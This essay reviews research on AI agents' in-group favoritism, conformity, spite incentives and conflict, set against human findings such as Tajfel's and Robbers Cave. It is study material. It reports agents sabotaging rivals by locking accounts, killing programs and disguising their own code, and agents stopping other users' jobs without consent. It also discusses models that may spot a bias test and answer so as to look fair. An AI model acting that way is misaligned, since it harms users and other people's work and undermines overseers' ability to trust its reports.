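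The label effect probably fell partly because agents that kept points had fewer to give away. In a smaller test, agents that could keep points kept about four of them, and the label effect was about 2.6 points. If agents that saw no labels split their points evenly, the in-group candidate got about 4.3 points and the out-group candidate 1.7. The option to keep points therefore cut the gap between the candidates by more than half, from 6 points to about 2.6, but lowered the in-group's share of the points given away only from 80% to about 72%.

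A language model can't spend points, so it is also unclear whether keeping them matters to it. With a log, GPT-5.6 Terra gave essentially all ten points to the in-group candidate. When Chen tested GPT-4.1 mini with amounts from 4 to 100 coins, the proportions stayed about the same.

The option to keep points may matter mainly because it changes the question. A choice between two candidates encourages all-or-nothing answers, and more than half of the answers in the smaller test gave everything to one candidate. That share fell to 25% when Chen deleted the sentence telling the agent that it would get nothing, though the payoffs were the same. It fell to zero when the agent could keep points. A useful further test would let the agent throw points away, giving it a third choice but nothing to gain.

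### What this implies about Tajfel's boys

Tajfel's boys also gave away only money they couldn't keep, so their choices don't show how much they would have sacrificed for their group. Chen's results add to the suspicion that costless tasks exaggerate favoritism.

But Chen's results don't show that the human effect would disappear if people had something to lose. People who could have kept the money still favored their own group in Harvey and Bourhis's Monopoly-money experiment and, slightly, in dictator games.

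People and models also respond differently when favoring their group costs them nothing. Tajfel's boys usually compromised between fairness and favoritism. In some later experiments, people stopped favoring their group when their own pay no longer depended on others, whereas Chen's agents made more extreme choices when the prompt told them they would get nothing. The comparison is loose, because that statement covered only the ten points being divided, but it gives some reason to doubt that favoritism has the same cause in people and models.

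### Copying what the group does

To find out what agents learn from the log, Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones:

- each group favors itself;
- everyone splits the points evenly;
- the agent's own group favors the other group;
- each group favors itself, but the in-group candidate has personally given the agent almost nothing, and the out-group candidate has given it 8 to 10 points every time.

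The agents then divided points in the costly version. Chen hid the group labels but left the handles visible, so an agent could still look up each candidate's group in the log. The table shows how much the agents favored the in-group candidate, with negative numbers where they favored the out-group candidate.

| Model | Groups favor themselves | Even splits | Own group favors the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
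|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

After a history of even splits, favoritism was between 0 and 1.6 points in all eighteen models. After a history in which the agent's own group had favored the out-group, all eighteen models favored the out-group too. A change in how many points the agents kept can't explain this reversal, so the reversal is much better evidence about the cause than the history effect alone.

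Chen concludes that the agents have no fixed loyalty to their group and conform to how they have seen its members behave. Chen chose the norm in advance, so this explanation avoids the problem that led Tajfel to abandon his own theory of norms.

Agents on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models had apparently learned a general rule that members favor their own group. Chen also moved agents into a different group and had them divide points between two strangers, one with the old label and one with the new. On those 14 models, the agents favored the new label. A simpler explanation for the earlier favoritism is that language models tend to continue any pattern in the text they are given, but agents that had only learned that Blues get more points should have kept favoring Blues.

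### Models that split evenly

GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies when it played real rounds, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did much the same. But Astra and Sonnet favored their own group by more than 5 points after seeing invented histories in which groups favored themselves.

In the real rounds, Astra's agents began with even splits, so each saw a history of even splits and copied it. When Chen showed Astra a biased log of only its own past choices, it favored its group by just 0.23 points. When the log contained only the other agents' choices, it favored its group by nearly 5 points. Fair agents like these may stay fair only as long as nobody introduces biased choices.

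Opus 5.5 copied groups that were generous to outsiders but hardly copied groups that favored themselves. GPT-4.1 nano also showed little favoritism in real rounds, but it responded only weakly to the invented histories too, so the log may have had little effect on its choices in general.

### One agent's record

The last column of the table shows whether agents judged a candidate by its group or by its own behavior. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest gave more to the stingy insider. When Chen displayed group labels, however, GPT-4.1 went from favoring the outsider by 1.6 points to favoring the insider by 0.5.

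Other tests added invented events to the agents' real histories. In one, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the rest went along with it. On 12 of 15 models, the agent then gave much less even to group members who had taken no part. It mostly kept the points for itself rather than giving them to the other group. Five rounds of mistreatment by the other group had no consistent effect on favoritism.

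Chen then compared ways to restore favoritism toward the group. Fifteen neutral rounds after the mistreatment ended, GPT-5.6 Terra favored its group by 2.3 points if nothing else had happened, 6.1 if the culprits had apologized, 6.9 if they had returned the points, and 9.3 if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded them. It still gave the culprits themselves almost nothing. The reprimand's larger effect fits Chen's explanation, because a reprimand shows what the group accepts.

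When an agent shared a prize with its group, the others treated that agent better but not the rest of the group, contrary to one of Chen's predictions. A single act of sharing seems to change an agent's reputation without establishing a norm.

The agents rarely changed groups when they had the chance. In another test, Chen gave the three groups different amounts of wealth and offered each agent a free move. With eight of the fifteen models, no agent accepted. When the richest other group invited them, 93% of GPT-4o's agents moved, but almost none of GPT-5.6 Terra's did. Social identity theory would predict more moves to the richer group when agents can move freely.

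### How much the wording matters

Chen also tried four wordings of the prompt. The costless label effect typically changed by 3 to 5 points from one wording to another. Calling the groups "teams" raised it to the maximum of 10 points on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Gaertner and Insko found that human results can also depend on wording.

The costly label effect stayed small under every wording, but the history effect was less robust. On GPT-4.1 mini, it fell from 3.77 points to −0.10 when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose. On nine stronger models, it stayed above 2 points throughout. Claims about smaller models should therefore be modest, since a researcher who had used only the prose prompt might have concluded that history doesn't affect them.

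### When the other group is human

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini a task much like Tajfel's. Each matrix had 13 columns. Column 7 treated both recipients about equally, and lower columns increasingly favored the in-group member. In one matrix, column 1 gave the in-group member 12 points and took 21 from the out-group member, while column 7 gave both 0. The table shows the average column the agents chose.

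| Out-group's loss for each point the in-group gains | Both recipients from the in-group | One from each group | One from each group, out-group described as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The agents favored their own group most when this hurt the other group least, but they still favored it when the other group lost more than their own gained. Every choice in the matrices that helped their own group also hurt the other, so this isn't clear evidence of hostility.

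When the agents believed that the other group was human, they treated both groups equally. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have learned a norm of treating people fairly. But the bias returned when the agents began to doubt that the other participants were human. The study is therefore evidence that agents may mistreat people they don't recognize as people, not that they generally prefer AI agents to humans.

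Two features of the prompts make the results harder to interpret. Each agent played a pupil at a boarding school, so it may have been favoring fellow pupils rather than fellow AI agents. The prompt also told each agent that its own outcome depended on what others gave it, so it may have favored its group because it expected the same in return. Participants in Tajfel's experiments may have done this too.

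### Whose answer to believe

Group membership can also affect which answers agents accept. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a persona, such as a software engineer who values logic, and had it answer a multiple-choice question. It then saw the answers of two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a different persona, and answered again. Among agents that had been right at first, the measure of bias was

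$$\text{bias} = P(\text{adopts similar peer's error}) - P(\text{adopts different peer's error})$$

On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, GPT-4o's bias was 20.8 percentage points when the two peers differed most in how similar they were to the agent, and 4.3 points when they differed least. When the peers differed most, GPT-4o answered 52.8% of the questions correctly if both peers were wrong, 58% if only the different peer was right, and 87% if only the similar peer was right. A correct answer from the different peer did not improve DeepSeek-V3's accuracy.

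A persona contains real information, so these groups are not minimal. In one example from the paper, the similar peer is a data scientist and the different peer is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. An agent might reasonably trust the data scientist on a technical question. Using many personas should partly balance this out, since an artist's similar peer would be another artist. Hiding the personas brought the bias close to zero, but it also removed any clues they gave about expertise.

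Choosing directly between two peers also seems to increase the bias. When GPT-4o saw only one peer's wrong answer on MMLU-Pro, it adopted that answer 38.3% of the time if the peer was similar and 30.8% if the peer was different.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, used labels that contain no such information. They told an agent that it was in Group Blue, then showed it a wrong answer that seven other participants had agreed on. All seven were in Group Blue in some trials and in Group Green in others. The researchers tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, along with results from a 1990 experiment on people by Abrams and colleagues.

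| Who answered | No groups | Wrong majority from own group | Wrong majority from other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32% | 58% | 8% |
| Models answering directly | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Models reasoning first | 6.7% | 8.0% | 4.8% |

The label mostly reduced the models' trust in outsiders and only slightly increased their trust in the in-group. This made the models more accurate, but only because the majority was always wrong. The experiment can't show whether they would also reject a correct answer from the other group.

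A single correct participant who disagreed with the majority didn't reliably help. Across groups defined arbitrarily, by model family, or by whether members were AI or human, the models adopted an in-group majority's error 16.7% of the time. The rate rose to 21.4% when one out-group member gave the correct answer. In the well-known conformity experiments with humans, one correct ally sharply reduces agreement with the majority.

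Models that reasoned before answering showed much less group bias. The agents in Lei and colleagues' main tests had to answer without reasoning, so those results may overstate the bias of agents that can reason first. Human majorities were an exception, as in the allocation task. The models adopted a human majority's error 11.8% of the time, not significantly different from the 13.3% when nobody had a label.

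### Labels in a team with one goal

In most multi-agent systems, agents work together instead of dividing points. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave teams of 9 to 25 agents tasks such as electing a leader. The agents ran on models from three to five developers, and the whole team succeeded or failed together. The conditions differed only in what the agents could see about each other.

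When language-model agents saw the names of each other's model families, they split into clusters whose members tended to follow one another's votes. Del Giudice and colleagues scored how well these clusters matched the labels, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. In leader elections, the score was 0.24 to 0.53 with family names and 0.02 to 0.08 without. When the researchers shuffled the names, the clusters mostly followed the false names. Color labels had a similar effect, so the reputation of a company like Google can't be the whole explanation.

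Across the cooperative tasks, teams that saw family names needed about 30% more rounds and 55% more text to reach a decision, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

Agents in these clusters may not have favored their own group for its own sake. Agents who have to agree on a leader have little information to base the choice on, and a shared color is an easy way to choose whom to follow. But clusters also formed when agents had to answer a science question with one correct answer, and the teams with labels got fewer answers right.

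These results are compatible with Chen's. An agent loses nothing by voting with its own color, and after a few rounds it has seen others do the same. The study doesn't separate the effect of the label from the effect of this history. Either way, a simple remedy is to hide the labels from the agents, since a system can usually keep track of which model is which without telling them.

### Have the models read about the experiment?

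Language models are trained on a great deal of psychology, so an agent that favors its group may be reproducing what it was trained on about Tajfel's experiments. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised a similar objection to an experiment in which paired models seemed to develop shared naming conventions, arguing that the models recognized the game and reproduced conventions from their training text. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who ran the experiment, agreed in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that this is an important problem but denied that it explained their results.

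The objection is strongest against the costless label effect. An agent that sees only two arbitrary groups and ten points to divide may reproduce the usual result from its training data. Chen replies that an agent repeating Tajfel's findings wouldn't favor the out-group after seeing its own group do so. This is a good answer for the history effect, but it doesn't rule out that the agents were reproducing findings from conformity experiments, which are also in their training data.

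Some models may also have split evenly because they recognized a test of bias and gave the answer that would look fair. Astra's results count against this explanation, because it stopped splitting evenly when given the invented histories. Opus 5.5 is harder to judge because it mostly did not copy favoritism.

The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits 576 simulations of societies from 350 papers against six requirements, including that agents shouldn't know what the experiment is about and that prompts shouldn't steer them toward the result. At least 91.1% of the simulations broke one or more. Six recent models correctly identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases, up from 50.8% in a smaller pilot with older models. At least half of the six models recognized every study of bargaining or dividing money that the audit could assess, and these are the studies most like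 Tajfel's.

A model that recognizes an experiment doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, but the audit also repeated five experiments with better controls. In one, the original prompt had told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share who believed a false news story fell from 56% to 33%. In another, the agents' patterns of friends and enemies matched a famous theory's predictions 61% of the time when the prompt listed everyone's relationships, but only 34% of the time when agents had to infer them from conversation. One result held up, as a few agents still ended up with many more friends than the rest even when they all had to get to know each other by talking.

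None of the five audited experiments used minimal groups, so the audit doesn't show how much of the favoritism would remain. The closest one tested whether agents follow a majority, which they did less when they heard the others' opinions in a discussion than when the prompt summarized them. This result is a reason to be cautious about the studies by Lei and colleagues and Soffer and colleagues, whose agents read short answers that the researchers had prepared. Chen's agents have actually dealt with each other, although their final decisions are also replies to a single prompt.

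The audit is mainly about simulations that researchers use to draw conclusions about people. For someone who runs a team of agents, the cause of the favoritism matters less, because outsiders lose the same number of points whether an agent favors its group out of conformity or because its training data described Tajfel's experiments. It matters more whether agents also favor their own group in ordinary work, where nothing in the prompt resembles a psychology experiment.

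## AI agents under competing and shared rewards

In ordinary work, one AI agent's success can depend on another's failure. Realistic conflict theory predicts hostility in such cases, whether or not the agents have group labels. In several experiments, agents harm each other when their goals conflict. But most of this harm helps the agent causing it reach its goal, so it isn't clear evidence of hostility.

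### Rivalry and hostility

A chess program takes its opponent's queen only when that helps it win. Harm that an agent does to increase its reward is strategic rivalry. Hostility is harm beyond what increases the agent's reward. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton make a similar distinction. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others as an end in itself, and they include spite toward a particular group.

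One harmful act can't show which of the two it is, but an experimenter can find out by raising the price. Suppose that an act takes $L$ points from the other team, and that each point they lose adds $k$ to the agent's reward. The highest price the agent will pay to do the act is

$$c^* = kL + h$$

where $h$ measures hostility. If the damage is worth 3 points to an agent and it stops at a price of 3, it is only a rival. If it will pay 5, then $h$ is 2. If it stops at 1, then $h$ is −2, and the agent is reluctant to do harm.

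The experimenter would have to check that the agent understands the payoffs and make sure the other team can't retaliate, since fear can also lead to attacks. If the agent would give up as much reward to harm a teammate, group membership doesn't explain the harm. An agent that has practiced in thousands of contests might also keep attacking out of habit after the prize is gone. If the attacks fade with a little more practice without the prize, habit is the better explanation.

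### Two teams and three weights

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn it a higher score, called the reward. When many agents learn together, the designer decides how much each agent's reward depends on the others' results.

Suppose there are two teams of equal size. Each agent's reward gives a weight $s$ to its own result, $t$ to its team's average and $e$ to the average of all agents, and the weights sum to one. An agent can do something that gives every member of its team, itself included, 1 point and costs every opponent 2. Its own result and its team's average both rise by 1, while everyone's average falls by half a point. Its reward changes by

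$$s \times 1 + t \times 1 + e \times \frac{1-2}{2} = (1-e) - \frac{e}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}e$$

The act increases the agent's reward as long as $e$, the weight on everyone's average, is below two thirds. At a weight of one half, the agent still gains a quarter of a point from an act that destroys twice as much as it creates. A smaller weight is enough to prevent more destructive acts. If the act took 9 points from each opponent, any weight above 0.2 would prevent it.

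Shifting weight between the agent's own result and its team's average makes no difference here, because the act raises both equally. It does matter when the agent loses points by attacking. Suppose each team has five members, and in an attack the attacker loses 2 points, each of its four teammates gains 1 and each opponent loses 2. The team's average rises by 0.4. An agent that puts no weight on everyone's average attacks only if it puts more than five sixths of its weight on its team's average and the rest on its own result. A selfish agent would not attack. An agent loyal enough to attack isn't hostile, since it attacks only to gain points for its team.

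### A prize for the leading team

Suppose that only the team with the higher average gets a reward. If the two averages are $A$ and $B$, only the lead, $A - B$, matters. Lowering the other team's average by 2 points helps as much as raising one's own by 2. A team therefore gains by giving up 1 point per member to take 2 from each opponent, the choice that Tajfel called maximum difference. In Tajfel's experiments that choice earned a boy nothing, so it suggested a wish to be ahead. Here it helps win the reward, so it only shows that the agent wants the reward.

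A designer could combine the prize with the earlier weights. Let each point of lead add $k$ to an agent's reward, and consider an act that costs every opponent 1 point and helps nobody. The reward changes by

$$k - \frac{e}{2}$$

This pure damage is never worthwhile without a prize, but with half the weight on everyone's average, it becomes worthwhile once $k$ exceeds a quarter. An all-or-nothing prize gives the strongest reason for sabotage when the teams are nearly level, because a small change in the lead is then most likely to decide the winner. The staff at Robbers Cave kept the scores close for most of the tournament.

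Caspar Oesterheld describes the same problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Researchers often test strategies in tournaments that rank all entrants together, so an entrant can gain by hurting an opponent, even if doing so slightly lowers its own score. The incentive weakens as more entrants join, since a random opponent is less likely to be a close rival. Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two pools, with each strategy playing only against the other pool and ranked only within its own. With 40 entrants, each would face 20 opponents instead of 39, which would make the ranking somewhat less reliable, but no entrant would gain a place by hurting an opponent.

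Macé and colleagues worry that agents selected for beating others might come to want the others to fail, and stay hostile after training even where hostility no longer benefits them. They recommend selecting agents by their absolute scores. This is a reasonable precaution, but their case for it is theoretical, and they say good tests for spite don't exist yet. Such tests are hard to design partly because people will sometimes want agents to punish cheating, which can look like spite.

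### Learning agents with mixed rewards

By 2022, reinforcement learning had produced strong teams in zero-sum games such as capture the flag and robot soccer, where teammates share a reward and hindering the other side is part of the game. That year, David Radke, Kate Larson and Tim Brecht began studying teams outside zero-sum games in two companion papers, *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* and *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*. In the second paper, they gave agents a reward with the same three weights as in the example above. They call these weights the agent's credo.

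In the first experiment, 25 agents in five teams played the prisoner's dilemma with random partners for a million episodes. An agent knew only which team its partner belonged to. In the main version, an agent that cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner 5. Agents rewarded only for their own results quickly learned to defect against everyone, and agents rewarded for everyone's average learned to cooperate with everyone. Agents rewarded only for their team's average cooperated with teammates, but almost all of them also cooperated with outsiders, even though their team lost a point each time and got no immediate return.

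Radke and colleagues suggest that the good results with teammates taught these agents to cooperate in general. Agents can evidently learn habits beyond those they are rewarded for, in this case a helpful one. But the agents rewarded for their team's results learned to cooperate in only five of nine combinations of costs and pairing rules.

The second experiment used the game Cleanup, with six agents in three teams of two. Agents score by picking apples, but apples grow only if an agent spends time cleaning a river, which earns nothing. The table shows the results for four sets of weights.

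| Weight on own / team / everyone | Average reward per agent | Typical division of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 230.3 | Four clean, two pick |
| 0.2 / 0 / 0.8 | 305.5 | Two clean, four pick |
| 0.2 / 0.8 / 0 | 299.4 | Two clean, four pick |
| 0.4 / 0.6 / 0 | 249.8 | Fewer than two clean full time |

Purely selfish agents did worst, but agents that shared all rewards also did worse than agents with a little self-interest. With rewards fully shared, the four cleaners got so much from the two pickers' apples that they never learned to pick. Designers therefore don't have to make agents care only about the group to get them to work well together.

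These results don't contradict the two-thirds rule. The worst that agents usually did to each other in these games was to withhold help or leave the cleaning to others. Agents in Cleanup can also punish each other with a beam, but the main results cover apples, cleaning and equality, so they provide little evidence about attacks. The experiments also had no prize for the leading team, so they can't show whether a modest weight on everyone's average would have prevented hostility if there had been such a prize.

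Later work addressed how to choose the weights. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) cites a framework by Radke and Kyle Tilbury that tunes the credo automatically. Researchers now also train teams of language models on mixed rewards. In *COSAC* (2026), the agents answer multiple-choice questions, and the reward combines the share of agents that answer correctly with a bonus for agreeing on the correct answer. If one agent in four is right and the other three agree on a wrong answer, the share is 0.25 and the bonus is zero. This mixture can affect how much the agents conform, but they don't compete against a rival.

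### A town where agents feel threatened

Abdurahman and colleagues studied threat between groups without any reward. They put 25 language-model agents in a virtual town for three simulated days and randomly divided them into Group A and Group B. The agents had jobs and personalities, and decided for themselves where to go and what to say. The researchers repeatedly added to each agent's perceptions and memory statements that it felt the other group threatened its own group's safety and resources (a "realistic threat") or its values and traditions (a "symbolic threat"). They ran the simulation ten times for each of the four combinations of realistic and symbolic threat.

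A second language model then judged which actions were hostile, such as shouting at members of the other group or planning violence. In a statistical model of the hourly rate of such actions, the coefficients were 0.33 for realistic threat, 0.16 for symbolic threat and −0.15 for the combination. If the model codes each threat as 0 or 1, these figures mean that

$$e^{0.33} \approx 1.39, \qquad e^{0.16} \approx 1.17, \qquad e^{0.33 + 0.16 - 0.15} \approx 1.40$$

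Realistic threat raised the rate of hostile actions by about 39%, symbolic threat raised it by 17%, and adding symbolic threat to realistic threat made almost no difference. Symbolic threat increased hostility almost entirely by making agents favor their own group, while realistic threat also increased it directly. This fits realistic conflict theory fairly well.

Since the agents couldn't earn anything, reward can't explain their hostile acts. But each agent was playing a character whose feelings were specified in the prompt, so the acts don't show that the agent itself was hostile. The comparison also exaggerates the effect of threat, because the prompts in the other conditions stated that the agents did *not* feel threatened, instead of leaving threat out.

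The results also depend on the choice of model. Abdurahman and colleagues used Mistral Small because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 produced no hostility in early tests or refused to take part. The study shows how a fairly unrestricted model acts when it believes there is a threat, but it doesn't show that agents in a contest will come to believe this.

Friendly contact with the other group predicted less hostility in the next hour, with a coefficient of −0.46. But the researchers didn't assign this contact, so agents who were already less hostile may have had more of it. Dividing the town into separate neighborhoods reduced hostility overall, but groups of 20 were more hostile than groups of 5, especially when the groups lived apart.

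The study's analysis of the model's internal activity may be its most useful part for telling rivalry from hostility. The researchers found a pattern of activity that distinguished hostile answers from peaceful ones. Adding this pattern while the model responded to new encounters raised the average hostility rating from 1.6 to 4.4 out of 5. If the pattern also appeared when agents in a contest did harm that brought them no advantage, that would be evidence that the harm wasn't purely strategic.

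### Contests between language models

In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), four leading models of the time debated a question, either normally or after reading in the prompt that only one could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform." Another model rated their answers for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery. Under the competitive prompt, the combined score on persuasive essays rose from 0.27 to 1.18, and the share of factual claims that held up fell from 0.50 to 0.26. On difficult search questions with a definite answer, the score rose only from 0.07 to 0.19, and accuracy fell slightly, from 0.24 to 0.20.

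Boasting and belittling an opponent might help a model win a debate that has no right answer, so this behavior looks like rivalry. Comments from a fair judge after each round reduced the score on the essays to 0.71, which also suggests that the models did what seemed likely to win. Ma and colleagues could have tested for hostility by announcing the winner and then letting the debaters comment on each other once more.

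Competition between teams can also improve relations within them. Tonini and Galke found that combining team competition with repeated play could increase cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With both in place, Phi-4 and Qwen3 cooperated especially often with their own teammates.

AI agents can come into conflict over ordinary work even when nobody mentions a contest. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a program on a shared computer, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model, with each run lasting up to four hours. The agents soon assumed somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down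 the others' programs, and disguised their own code as somebody else's.

These agents had no group labels and no earlier grievance, so incompatible goals were enough to start the fight. It is less clear whether the fight was hostile, because shutting down a rival's program also protected an agent's own, as its instructions required. The way many runs ended also suggests rivalry rather than hostility. Some agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and weren't malicious, then apologized, removed their sabotage and asked a human to decide. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

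### One agent for each user

Agents can also get in each other's way when their users merely want the same limited resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single agent, the coordinator, that served all the users. It used 77 scenarios across four settings, usually with 20 runs per scenario. The users shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The table shows results for two models when the separate agents could send each other messages.

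| Setting and measure | Opus 5: one agent / separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent / separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Software queue: share of the best possible value | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 71% | 74% / 65% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honored it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

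Some of the separate agents did harm each other. With the shared computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. However, runs with this interference usually produced more value than runs of the same scenario without it. The agents may have been clearing away less valuable jobs, or the agents that interfered may also have been more active in general. Either explanation fits the higher value better than a wish to do harm does.

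Much of the loss came from agents that did too little. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, agents often placed the order before reading their messages. The special request had reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but that agent had read it in only 47% to 67%. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs and blocked checkout until the agent had read everything, 73% honored the request, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. This improvement suggests that some failures came from unread messages rather than from agents deliberately ignoring each other's users.

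A coordinator serves everyone's interests and also has everyone's information, so comparing it with separate agents mixes two differences. A test in the software queue helps separate them. When Opus 5's separate agents all knew the release manager's order of priority, they reached about 97% of the best possible value, more than the coordinator. They were still separate agents, but they shared a standard for whose work came first, somewhat like the superordinate goals that helped at Robbers Cave. The exact figure is uncertain because the test used only five runs per scenario.

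### How far the boys are a guide to the agents

The best argument for applying the human findings to AI agents is that agents, like people, copy the norms they observe and fight over things that only one of them can have. Chen found such copying when histories of sharing changed whom agents favored. The truces in Anthropic's experiment also resemble the peace at Middle Grove, since both came after the two sides concluded that someone else had caused the trouble.

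But agents may lack much of what drove the boys. The Rattlers wanted revenge, and there is little sign of this in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). Its agents played a game about contributing to a common fund, in which they could pay to punish each other. When people punish generous contributors, it can be a form of retaliation, but the punishment an agent received in one round barely predicted the punishment it gave in the next (the correlation was between −0.13 and 0.12, depending on model size). The Rattlers also took the knives after losing the tournament, whereas some Mythos 5 agents in the fight over programming languages held a speed contest and the losers gave up their claims.

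Agents aren't necessarily safer than the Robbers Cave boys, because an agent can wreck a rival's work without anger if its instructions give it a reason to. The human findings about what starts a conflict therefore probably apply to agents better than the findings about what keeps it going, and designers should worry more about incompatible goals than about group names.

Agents are also more alike than the boys were. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their copy of a project. One aggressive boy can start a fight even in a mostly peaceful group. If copies of a model always make the same decision, fights may start less often, but every copy will attack at once when one starts.
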